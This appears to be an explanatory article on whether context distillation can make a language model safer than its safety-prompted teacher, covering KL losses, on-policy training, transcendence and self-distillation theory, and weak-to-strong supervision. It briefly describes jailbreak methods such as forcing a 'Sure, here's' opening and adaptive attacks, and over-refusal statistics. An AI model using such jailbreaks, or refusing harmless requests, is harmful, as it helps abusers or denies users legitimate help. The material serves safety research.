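# Can a model trained to imitate a prompted version of itself become safer than that prompted version?

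## What does it mean to train a model to imitate a prompted version of itself?

Context distillation trains a language model to behave without a given instruction the way it already behaves with that instruction in its prompt. The instruction can be anything that fits in a prompt, such as a task description, worked examples, or a persona. The method is appealing for safety rules because the model provides its own training signal, so nobody has to write thousands of refusals by hand.

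Suppose a user asks a model for help breaking into a neighbour's house. Without instructions, the model begins its reply with "Sure" and explains how to force a window. If a page of safety rules comes before the request, the same model declines, although its weights (the numbers that training sets) haven't changed. A developer then makes a second copy of the model and adjusts its weights over many such requests until it declines without the rules in its input. The copy with the rules is the teacher, the copy in training is the student, and the rules are the safety prompt.

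One would expect a student that learns only by imitation to be about as safe as its teacher, or slightly less safe. Whether it can become safer depends on what the training compares at each step and on how one measures safety.

### What the student copies

A language model generates a reply one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. At temperature zero, the program always picks the most likely token. At higher temperatures, less likely tokens have a greater chance of being picked, so the same model can refuse a request nine times and comply the tenth.

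A system prompt is text that a developer places ahead of the user's message. Because the model takes this text into account, it shifts the probabilities of everything that follows. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists safety constraints among the common uses of system prompts, and gives as a drawback that the model has to process the prompt with every request. A prompt can also affect behavior it doesn't spell out. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used a prompt of about 4,600 words containing fourteen invented conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. The assistant never refused a dangerous request in these conversations, yet the prompt also improved the models' scores on harmlessness.

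In the older form of distillation, one model labels inputs and a different, often smaller, model learns to reproduce the labels. In context distillation, the two models start with identical weights and differ only in the text each is given.

To train the student, a developer needs a number for how far its probabilities are from the teacher's. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the next token $v$,

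$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose only two openings matter for the burglary request, "I" (as in "I can't help with that") and "Sure". The teacher gives them probabilities of 95% and 5%, and the untrained student gives them 20% and 80%. Using natural logarithms, the divergence is about 1.34 with the teacher's distribution first and about 1.91 with the student's first. The order matters because each disagreement is weighted by its probability under the first distribution. Forward KL puts the teacher first, so it mainly penalises the student for giving "I" too little probability, while reverse KL puts the student first and mainly penalises it for giving "Sure" too much.

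*PolicyAlign* (2026) argues that the reverse order is better for safety because the student need not cover every refusal the teacher might plausibly write, as long as it avoids replies that break the policy. This is sensible but not settled, and some safety methods mix the two orders equally. Either way, the divergence is smallest only when the student and teacher agree exactly.

### The original loss and a general recipe

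The loss that Askell and colleagues introduced under the name of context distillation is short:

$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big).$$

Here $C$ is the fixed prompt, $X$ is text from a large corpus, $p_0$ is the initial model and $p_\theta$ is the model being trained. $p_\theta$ learns to assign the same probabilities to $X$ alone that $p_0$ assigns to $X$ when it follows $C$.

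A simpler idea would be to fine-tune the model on the prompt itself, that is, to continue its training with the prompt's text as data. Askell and colleagues reject this because a prompt is a tiny dataset, and training on it can damage the model's other abilities. It also teaches the model to produce text like the prompt, when the aim is for the model to act as though the prompt had just come before. For example, a model prompted with the numbers 1 to 63 predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the same list becomes very good at counting, but it does not predict that a fresh text will start with 64. Similarly, a model fine-tuned on safety rules becomes more likely to recite rules, which does not mean it will follow them.

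The team put the prompt before text samples, half from ordinary pretraining data and half from Stack Exchange questions, and ran their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, on the result. At every position they stored the fifty most likely next tokens with their log-probabilities and grouped all other tokens into a fifty-first category. They then trained models of every size on these stored numbers. Only the 52-billion-parameter model was therefore imitating a prompted version of itself, since the smaller models were trained on the larger model's outputs.

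The distilled models performed nearly as well as the prompted ones. Among the larger models, prompting and distillation reduced the toxicity of generated text by similar amounts. Contractors who talked to both versions preferred the prompted one about 53% of the time, which the team treats as weak evidence that distillation had made the model worse. This comparison tested helpfulness and honesty, so it is not direct evidence about refusals.

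A year later Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, generalised the method into a recipe with four components. The developer chooses a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of raw inputs, which for safety would be a mix of harmful and harmless requests. A teacher template turns each input into the teacher's full prompt, here by adding the safety rules. A student template does the same for the student, and in safety work it usually adds nothing. Finally, an answer extractor $f$ keeps the part of the teacher's output that the student should learn, for instance the reply without the reasoning that led to it. Training then maximises

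$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid T_{\text{teacher}}(x))}\Big[\log P_{\text{student}}\big(f(y) \mid T_{\text{student}}(x)\big)\Big],$$

the log-probability that the student gives to the teacher's extracted answer, while the teacher's weights stay fixed. Because a single sampled answer is a noisy target, the three authors in practice minimised a token-by-token KL divergence, with 100 sampled tokens standing in for the teacher's full distribution at each position.

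In tests by Snell and colleagues on ten language tasks, a teacher given full instructions scored 43.4 on Rouge-L, which measures overlap with reference answers. The student, given only the input, scored 9.0 before distillation and 34.7 after, so training closed about three quarters of the gap. They say the teacher's score is generally an upper bound for the student's, except when the student learns from several teacher prompts at once. But in one of their experiments, a small model that wrote out its working added eight-digit numbers correctly 93% of the time, and a student trained only on its final answers reached 95% without writing out any working. The upper bound is therefore a rule of thumb, though the two-point difference may not mean anything.

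### Who writes the training text

Both of these methods train the student on text that it did not write. The newer alternative is to let the student write and have the teacher grade. Yu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Instruct, Not Answer*, set the two losses side by side. With $x$ for the request, $c$ for the teacher's extra context, $y$ for a response and $y_{<i}$ for its tokens before position $i$, the off-policy loss is

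$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{off}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{teacher}(\cdot \mid c,\,x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{teacher}(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<i}) \,\|\, \text{student}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i})\big)\right]$$

and the on-policy loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{student}(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{teacher}(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<i}) \,\|\, \text{student}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i})\big)\right].$$

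The only change is in the subscript of the expectation, which names the author of $y$.

In off-policy training, the teacher answers the burglary request with "I can't help with that." Training compares the two models' predictions at each token of this reply. The predictions differ sharply at the first token, but they probably already match after "I", "I can't" and so on, because even the untrained student would finish a refusal that had got this far. The student is never trained on replies that start badly, so if it later samples "Sure" anyway, training has not covered what comes next.

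In on-policy training, the student writes the reply, such as "Sure, start with the back windows." The teacher, with the safety rules in its context, only gives its next-token probabilities at each position of that reply. Before the first token it favours "I", as before. After "Sure," it might favour "but I can't help with breaking in", and the student then learns to refuse even after it has started to comply. Or, given a reply that already helps with the crime, the teacher might favour continuing it, and the student then learns to continue.

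Experiments can partly settle which of these happens. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured the divergence between a small model with a safety prompt and the same model without one, across 500 replies that the unprompted model had written to harmful requests. The divergence peaked within the first ten tokens and faded after about the thirtieth. Much of it was on opening words such as "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly". The prompted model, as the teacher, therefore mostly corrects how the reply begins.

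*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model can teach itself because it can sometimes judge a continuation better than it can produce one unaided, and extra context widens that advantage. The case for on-policy training is that a student otherwise gets no correction on its own mistakes, which then compound over a long reply. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) provides some direct evidence on safety. It distilled a safer model into a standard one of the same size and found that on-policy training worked clearly better than off-policy training, which could leave the student less robust than a model with ordinary safety training. However, the teacher was a different model, not the student with a prompt.

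"Itself" is also ambiguous, because the student changes as it trains. The teacher can be a frozen copy of the starting model, or it can be the current student with the prompt added, in which case the teacher changes too. Ye and colleagues compared the two and found that training was more stable with the frozen teacher, while training with the changing teacher could diverge after some steps. On a box-pushing puzzle, the student reached 53.9% with the frozen teacher and 18.8% with the changing one. On medical questions, it reached 56.8% and 50.0%, respectively.

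### What counts as safer

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. The requests may be plain or disguised. A jailbreak is an input altered to make the model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, for example by adding an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's". An adaptive attack also adjusts its attempts based on the target model's responses. In one well-known version, a second model repeatedly rewrites the request, using the target's replies and a judge's scores as feedback.

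The opposite failure is over-refusal, or turning down harmless requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a programming question that contains the word "kill". Safety training that makes a model stricter on harmful requests can also make it stricter on harmless ones like this.

With these measures, papers report safety gains against three different yardsticks, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

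Many studies compare the student with the starting model without a prompt. Fu and colleagues, for instance, cut one small model's attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 83.2% to 4.4%. This large drop shows that the training worked. But their results tables don't include the starting model with its safety prompt, so we can't tell from the drop whether the student matched its teacher.

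Comparing the student with the prompted teacher on the same inputs is a more demanding test than comparing it with the unprompted model. In Snell and colleagues' language tasks, the student scored nearly four times as high as the unprompted model but still almost nine points below the teacher. Ye and colleagues report the base, prompted and distilled models in one table, so readers can make both comparisons.

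We can also compare the student with the prompted teacher under attack, since two models that refuse every plain request may still differ when somebody disguises the requests or argues with the rules. The attacker has to develop attacks separately for each model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish direct attacks, which an attacker develops on the target itself, from transfer attacks, which are developed on another system. Jailbreaks tuned on the teacher and replayed on the student would make the student look safer than it is.

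Determining whether a student is safer than its prompted teacher requires two comparisons between them, one on the same inputs and one under attack. Showing that the student is safer than the unprompted model is not enough.

### A fair test

Sampling settings can make equally safe models appear to differ. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four models on 876 harmful requests, running each request at four temperatures with five random seeds. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests did not get the same verdict (refusal, partial answer or compliance) in all twenty runs. Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% of verdicts changed across seeds, partly because of noise in the hardware and in the judge. If a student beats its teacher by two or three points on one sample per request, that is weak evidence that the student is safer.

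The number of attempts matters even more. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a published comparison that counted one attack as successful if any of 392 sampled responses was harmful, but sampled only one response per request for the other attack. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. The student and teacher therefore need to be tested with the same temperature, number of tries and rule for counting a success.

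They also need a judge that errs in the same way on both. In an example from the same paper, two systems each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is right on 80% of the outputs of each. But it overcounts harmful answers for one system and undercounts them for the other, so it reports rates of 60% and 46%. This is a concern for distillation because a teacher with rules in its context may word its refusals differently from a student without them.

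We have to measure over-refusal alongside the attack success rate, because a student that refused everything would beat any teacher on attacks alone. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both across 21 open models and found almost no correlation (r = −0.03), so neither rate can substitute for the other. One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both.

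## In theory, can an imitator be safer than what it imitates?

A perfect imitator can't be safer than what it imitates. If training brings the KL divergence to zero on every possible request, the student gives each reply the same probability as the teacher does. It therefore refuses both the burglary request and harmless requests exactly as often as the teacher. Any advantage over the teacher has to come from imperfect imitation or from running the two models under different settings.

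*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this ceiling for a student that learns from several teachers at once. Given unlimited training data and the ability to represent any distribution, the student with the lowest loss reproduces the average of the teachers' distributions, so its expected score is the average of their scores. At least one teacher must score at least that high, so the student can't beat the best teacher. If there is only one teacher, the student's expected score equals that teacher's.

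In practice, students rarely match their teachers that closely. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) reports that image classifiers often predict quite differently from their teachers, even when the student has enough capacity to match the teacher exactly. In one experiment, adding synthetic images to the training set made students match their teacher more closely but lowered their test accuracy.

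### How far a near-perfect copy can stray

A small divergence limits how much the two models' refusal rates can differ. For one request, let $P$ be the student's distribution over complete replies and $Q$ the teacher's, and let $p$ and $q$ be their probabilities of refusing. Sort every possible reply into two bins, refusals and everything else. Merging outcomes can't increase a KL divergence, so

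$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)\;\ge\;p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The right-hand side is at least $2(p-q)^2$. To see why, hold $p$ fixed and subtract $2(p-q)^2$ from it. The difference is zero at $q=p$, and its derivative with respect to $q$ is

$$(q-p)\left(\frac{1}{q(1-q)}-4\right).$$

Since $q(1-q)$ never exceeds 1/4, the second factor is never negative. The difference therefore falls or stays level until $q$ reaches $p$ and rises or stays level afterwards, so it never drops below zero. Rearranging gives

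$$|p-q|\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)}.$$

This is a case of Pinsker's inequality, which Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, apply to a student under attack.

With a KL divergence of 0.02, the refusal rates can differ by at most $\sqrt{0.01}=0.1$, or 10 percentage points, in either direction. If the teacher refuses half the time, the student might refuse about 40% or about 60% of the time. The bound is loose near the extremes. If the teacher refuses 90% of the time, solving the two-bin inequality directly gives a student rate between about 83.5% and 95.4%. A developer therefore can't tell from a low loss whether the student is safer than the teacher.

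The divergence in this bound covers the whole reply, whereas training losses are often averages per token. Over a 200-token reply, an average of 0.0001 per token adds up to 0.02, and an average of 0.01 adds up to 2. With a divergence of 2, the bound allows a gap of 100 points, the largest possible.

The choice between forward and reverse KL also affects how strongly training penalizes a student for being safer than its teacher. If the teacher refuses 90% of the time and the student always refuses, the reverse KL can be as low as $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.105. The forward KL is infinite, because the student gives no probability to compliant replies that the teacher sometimes writes. Reverse KL therefore penalizes a student much less for dropping the teacher's occasional failures, though it still pulls the student back towards a 90% refusal rate.

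### Random and systematic errors

Whether a student model can avoid its teacher's errors depends mostly on what those errors have in common. Suppose three teachers each answer 10% of harmful requests.

One of them fails by chance. It refuses every request with a probability of 90%.

Another fails on particular wordings, and its failures follow no pattern. For example, it always refuses to explain how to "force" a sash window but always explains how to "jimmy" one.

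The last fails on a recognisable kind of request. It answers whenever the user says the burglary is for a novel, which happens in 10% of requests.

The table gives the share of harmful requests that each teacher answers, and the share that an idealised student of each would answer.

| Teacher's error | Teacher, temperature 1 | Teacher, temperature 0 | Student, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By chance, on any request | 10% | 0% | 0% |
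| On scattered wordings | 10% | 10% | 0% to 10% |
| On every request set in a novel | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Limited capacity and limited data help when the wordings that make the teacher comply are scattered. A student that has seen too few examples to learn those wordings will treat all break-in requests alike and refuse each with a probability of about 90%. This alone doesn't make it safer, since it still fails about 10% of the time. But training does make the student safer if a program always picks each model's most likely reply. The student then refuses every time, while the teacher still explains how to jimmy the window when a request uses one of those wordings.

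Smoothing is not a dependable way to make the student safer, though. In context distillation the student starts with the teacher's weights, so it probably reacts to the word "jimmy" in much the same way before training begins. Smoothing also removes correct exceptions along with the errors. If the teacher rightly helps the one person in ten who is locked out of their own house, a student that misses the distinction will refuse that person too, so its over-refusal rises as its attack success rate falls.

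Requests set in novels are different because the pattern is easy to learn. A student that imitates well learns to answer them, and with more data from the same teacher it only learns the exception more precisely.

### What low temperature adds

Lowering the temperature exaggerates whatever preference a model already has. If only two openings are possible and the model gives refusal a probability $p$, then at temperature $T$ it refuses with probability

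$$\frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T}+(1-p)^{1/T}}.$$

A 90% chance of refusing rises to 98.8% at $T=0.5$ and 99.98% at $T=0.25$, while a 40% chance falls to 31% and then 16%. Low temperature therefore makes errors rarer if the model makes them less than half the time, and more common if it makes them more than half the time.

Zhang and colleagues build their theory on this effect. They define transcendence as a student scoring higher than its best teacher, and they prove that it happens at low enough temperatures exactly when always picking the student's most likely answer beats every teacher. This holds when a single teacher usually gives the best answer but sometimes picks one uniformly at random. It also holds when several teachers each answer correctly on one part of the subject and guess at random elsewhere.

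The researchers tested the idea on chess. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next character in written records of games from the website Lichess. Each model had 50 million parameters. One saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The researchers rated each model over 300 games against Stockfish, a chess engine, set to three levels. At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models both played at around 1500. The 1500 model didn't play above 1500.

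The improvement came from avoiding blunders in a small number of positions. For the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak players blunder in different ways, so their blunders cancel out when the model picks the most popular move. The team found less variety in the moves of players near 1500.

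The result doesn't carry over directly to a prompted language model, because a developer can lower the temperature of a prompted teacher but not of a human chess player. If the student and teacher have the same distribution, any advantage the student has at temperature 0 over the teacher at temperature 1 comes from the temperature setting rather than the training. Running both at the same lower temperature gives them the same sharper distribution and removes the student's advantage.

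A student trained on several teachers can still be safer than each of them when all are sampled at the same temperature. Suppose a developer writes three safety prompts. The first always fails on weapons, the second on fraud and the third on burglary, and each works perfectly on the other two topics. A student trained equally on all three learns to refuse requests on each topic two thirds of the time. At temperature 0 its answer is in effect the teachers' majority vote, so it refuses requests on all three topics, while each teacher still fails on one. This requires teachers that fail on different topics, which a single safety prompt does not provide.

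*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory and shows how much it relies on varied errors. The researchers invented a network of facts about fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on the experts' text. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. The experts' false beliefs were independent by design, and the paper points out that real non-experts often share misconceptions, which voting can't remove. Many replies from one prompted teacher are closer to answers from people who share a misconception than to answers from these independent experts.

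Refusals also differ from chess moves and invented facts in how their errors are distributed. When errors are spread over many wrong answers, the right answer can be the most likely one with only a small share of the probability. A model that fails to refuse usually complies, so refusal needs a majority of the probability to be the most likely response.

A model that refuses most of the time can still comply every time at temperature 0, because temperature acts on single tokens, not whole replies. Suppose a model begins 40% of its replies with "Sure" and refuses in the other 60%, opening with "I" 25% of the time, "Sorry" 20% and "Unfortunately" 15%. At temperature 0 it begins every reply with "Sure", because that is the most likely first token.

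### Are refusal errors random?

How much safer a student could become this way depends on how much of the teacher's failure is due to chance. Measurements on ordinary safety-trained models give a rough idea of that share, though these models had no safety prompt.

Chance seems to explain many of a model's harmful answers to harmful requests without jailbreaks. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tests Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 313 such requests. At temperature 0, the model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. At temperature 1, with 10,000 replies drawn per request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. Most of the requests therefore have a small but real chance of a harmful answer that low temperature would remove, though the 1.6% would remain.

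A low temperature doesn't always make failures this rare. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), the failure rate rose steadily with temperature but was already about 5.5% at temperature 0.

Larsen found that four models gave consistent verdicts on most requests, but that the verdicts became less stable as the temperature rose. At temperature 1, an average of 19.4% of requests got different verdicts across random seeds. Yet the models also complied least often at that temperature, in 3.0% of cases. Larsen suspects that replies at higher temperatures were sometimes too incoherent to help anyone, in which case the low compliance rate isn't a sign of better judgement.

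The unstable requests also clustered by subject. Keyword matching found 112 requests about copyrighted material. The models complied with 45.9% of these, and for 89.3%, fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed on a verdict. Verdicts on self-harm requests hardly varied. Rounding to the most likely reply would be risky on the copyright requests, because the models were almost evenly split and the most likely reply to some of those requests would be to comply.

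Imitation is least likely to help against jailbreaks, because a wording that works reliably exploits a systematic error, and lowering the temperature only makes the attack more reliable. The theory of transcendence therefore gives some reason to expect fewer accidental failures on plain requests, but little reason to expect better resistance to a determined attacker.

### Can retraining clean up errors by itself?

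A separate body of theory covers why retraining a model on its own predictions can improve it. The proposed explanation, which does not involve temperature, is that retraining changes which patterns the model keeps.

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, give the classic result. They study regression, meaning the fitting of a curve to noisy data points, with an ℓ2 penalty that favours simpler curves. After the first fit they discard the original labels, fit a new curve to the first curve's predictions, and repeat. Their mathematics splits the labels into components, from broad patterns to fine detail. Each fit multiplies a component by

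$$\frac{d}{c+d},$$

where $d$ is large for the patterns that the penalty favours and $c$ measures the strength of the penalty.

This example keeps $c$ at 1, although in the theory it changes from round to round. Each fit shrinks a broad pattern with $d=10$ to 91% of its size and a fine detail with $d=0.1$ to 9%. After the original fit and two rounds of self-distillation, 75% of the pattern and less than 0.1% of the detail remain. If the detail was noise, the student is now more accurate than its teacher. With more rounds, the useful pattern also fades, and the curve eventually collapses to zero.

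This would help with safety only if the teacher's failures resembled fine detail and the right policy was the broad pattern. The burglary teacher that mishandles the word "jimmy" fits that description, but the one that mishandles requests framed as novels doesn't. The correct handling of a rare, cleverly disguised request may also be fine detail, which the same process would erase. The theorem concerns a teacher that has fitted noisy labels too closely, whereas a prompted teacher errs because it misinterprets or fails to follow its rules.

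Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, bring the idea closer to how people train neural networks. They prove that in linear regression, gradient descent, the standard step-by-step training method, produces a similar bias towards the strongest patterns without an explicit penalty. In more than 20 experiments on classifying images and text, they found that students usually exaggerate their teachers' confidence. On most of the text tasks, the student was even more confident where the teacher was already confident.

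If refusals behaved the same way, a teacher that refuses 90% of the time would produce a student that refuses somewhat more often, even at temperature 1. But a teacher that usually complies with requests set in novels would produce a student that complies with them even more often. Exaggeration therefore improves safety only where the teacher is already mostly right. *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (2025), which analyses linear classifiers with noisy labels, found that the most useful teacher gives more extreme probabilities than the model's own best predictions. This suggests that a developer might do better to sharpen the teacher's probabilities than to copy them exactly.

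*Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) offers a different explanation, based on data that a model can recognise in more than one way. For example, a network can identify a car by its wheels or its headlights. Suppose 80% of the pictures show both features, 10% show only wheels and 10% show only headlights. A network tends to learn just one of the two features, depending on its random starting weights. If it learns wheels, it can classify 90% of the pictures, and it memorises the remaining training pictures. It then fails on new pictures that show only headlights.

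A second network, trained from different random weights to match the first one's probabilities, may learn to detect headlights on its own and wheels from its teacher. In the theorem, the first network's error is between $0.49\mu$ and $0.51\mu$, where $\mu$ is a constant that depends on the data. After this self-distillation, the error is at most $0.26\mu$, and averaging several independent networks reduces it to $0.01\mu$. In practice, self-distillation also raised the accuracy of one standard network from 71.7% to 73.1% on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, and an average of ten networks reached 76.9%.

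Harmful requests could be data of this kind, since a model might recognise them by dangerous words or by the user's apparent purpose. But the gain depends on the student starting from fresh random weights, so that it can discover a feature its teacher missed. A context-distilled student inherits its teacher's weights and features, so it lacks the theorem's main source of improvement.

Pareek, Du and Oh (2024), in *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*, prove the largest gains. In linear regression with $d$ input variables, repeated self-distillation can cut the avoidable part of the error by a factor of up to about $d$, compared with both ordinary fitting and a single round. In each round the student fits a weighted mix of the true labels $y$ and the previous model's predictions $\hat{y}$:

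$$\xi\,\hat{y}+(1-\xi)\,y.$$

The developer tunes every weight $\xi$ on held-out data. The theorem also requires that the data vary by a different amount in each direction and that the true relationship lie along only one of those directions. If the data varies equally in all directions, or the true relationship involves all of them equally, self-distillation does no better than a well-tuned ordinary fit.

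Results on real data were also mixed. Two rounds of self-distillation cut the error on a set of air quality measurements by 47%, from 2.01 to 1.06, but self-distillation brought no improvement on a set of household energy readings.

The best weights for the air quality data were −0.9 and −16.2. A negative $\xi$ pushes the student away from the previous model's predictions, so this student was doing nearly the opposite of imitation. It could do this only because it also had the true labels. Context distillation has no true labels, and $\xi$ stays at 1. The equivalent of a true label would be an independent judgment of whether each of the teacher's replies was safe.

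*Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (Dang, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) studies the setting closest to context distillation. The student gets new inputs and the teacher's predictions for them, but no true labels. It may beat its teacher or do considerably worse. The paper also discusses an earlier theoretical result, which shows that the student can't improve when the teacher already smooths its predictions too much.

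They then combine the two models' predictions:

$$(1-\xi)\,f_{\text{teacher}}(x)+\xi\,f_{\text{student}}(x).$$

With the best $\xi$, this mixture outperforms the teacher for almost every choice of penalties in ridge regression (linear regression with an ℓ2 penalty). But Dang and colleagues prove that no method can find the best $\xi$, which may be negative, from only the teacher's predictions and unlabelled inputs. A small set of correctly labelled examples is enough to estimate it.

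I take this to be the most relevant of the theorems.

This implies that a developer who has only the teacher's replies may well produce a safer student, but needs some independent judgement of safety to know that the student is safer or to choose the settings that make it so.

### Requests outside the training set

All of this applies only to requests like those in training. The loss doesn't directly limit what the student does on other requests. Akhondzadeh and colleagues make this precise by treating a model's probabilities at different points in a reply as independent. Under that assumption, two models can have the same training loss even if, after a compliant opening that training never covered, one always returns to a refusal and the other never does. Real networks share weights across inputs, so training on one request does affect others, but the theory doesn't determine whether the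 effect makes the student safer or less safe.

Abreu and colleagues describe a form of transcendence in which a model combines facts from different experts to answer a question that none of them could. A student might similarly learn from some examples to refuse weapons requests and from others to recognise harmful requests framed as fiction. It might then refuse a weapons request set in a novel, even though its teacher would have answered it. This would happen only if the combined rule were easier for the student to learn than the teacher's exceptions, and training on the teacher's answers to such requests would make it less likely.

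Even within the training set, a low average can hide large differences. Suppose the divergence, with the student's distribution first, averages 0.02 per request, but all of it comes from 1% of requests, where it equals 2. A divergence of 2 allows the student to comply every time on those requests while the teacher complies 13.5% of the time. The overall refusal rate would then fall by less than one percentage point, which could easily go unnoticed on an ordinary benchmark. The student could equally be the safer model on that 1%. But an attacker looks for the requests on which a model is weakest, so extra safety on some requests doesn't make up for a new weakness on others.

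## What do students of weaker teachers show?

Weak-to-strong training fine-tunes a more capable model on labels from a less capable one. Researchers use it as a stand-in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems that understand a task better than they do. The students often outperform the teachers they imitate, even when the teachers' errors are systematic, so the method may show how a student could become safer than its prompted teacher.

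### The original experiments

At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained three models for each task. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label a fresh set of examples. They then fine-tuned a large model on the small model's labels, errors included. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels, to estimate the best result it could reach. Their score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

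$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak teacher}}.$$

One of the paper's side experiments used image classifiers. The teacher, a 2012 network called AlexNet, classified 56.6% of images correctly. A much stronger vision model reached 74.9% when trained with correct labels and 64.2% when trained with AlexNet's labels. It therefore gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points over AlexNet, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 41.5%. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of zero, and one that matches its own accuracy with correct labels has a PGR of 100%. A higher PGR doesn't always mean a better model. Another student of AlexNet had a PGR of 57.8% but classified only 60.7% of images correctly, because it reached just 63.7% even with correct labels.

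The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, and the results differed sharply between three kinds of task.

For language tasks, the team turned 22 datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment into yes-or-no questions. Students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half.

On chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move, students recovered over 40% of the gap when the teacher was only a little smaller, and almost none of it when the teacher was tiny. With the same teacher, larger students recovered a smaller share. Some large students of very weak teachers even did worse than the same model with no fine-tuning, so training on the weak labels had reduced an ability they already had.

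Reward modelling means predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. Developers use these predictions to train chatbots, so this is the closest of the three tasks to safety training. It also gave the worst results, with students usually recovering about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

The students partly copied their teachers' mistakes. In many cases, they agreed with the teacher noticeably more often than the teacher was right. On the reward task, students with much weaker teachers often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one pass through the training data. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, plain training should lead to perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to copy them.

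To discourage copying, the team added what they call an auxiliary confidence loss. It trains the student towards a mixture of the teacher's prediction and its own:

$$(1-\alpha)\,f_w(x)+\alpha\,\hat f(x).$$

Here $f_w(x)$ is the teacher's probability that the answer is yes, and $\hat f(x)$ is the student's prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The weight $\alpha$ rises early in training, to 0.75 for the largest students. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 30% and the student gives it 90%. With $\alpha$ at 0.75, the target is $0.25\times0.3+0.75\times1$, or 82.5%, so training mostly preserves the student's prediction.

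On the language tasks, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest student of the weakest teacher. It helped little or did harm when the two models were close in size. The rounding requires knowing roughly how common each answer is, which is practical only for tasks with few possible answers.

### What researchers have found since

Those results date from 2023, and AI agents have since done much better on the kind of task that went worst, predicting which chatbot reply people prefer. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered at best 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

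The successful methods relied heavily on what the student had already learned. One, with a PGR of 93%, used no labels to find a pattern in the student's internal activations that separates better replies from worse ones. It gave more weight to examples on which this pattern agreed with the teacher. It also favoured versions of the student that chose the same reply regardless of the order in which the two were shown. Another method, with a PGR of 78%, estimated how often the teacher errs on different kinds of example and combined the teacher's labels with the student's own first judgement.

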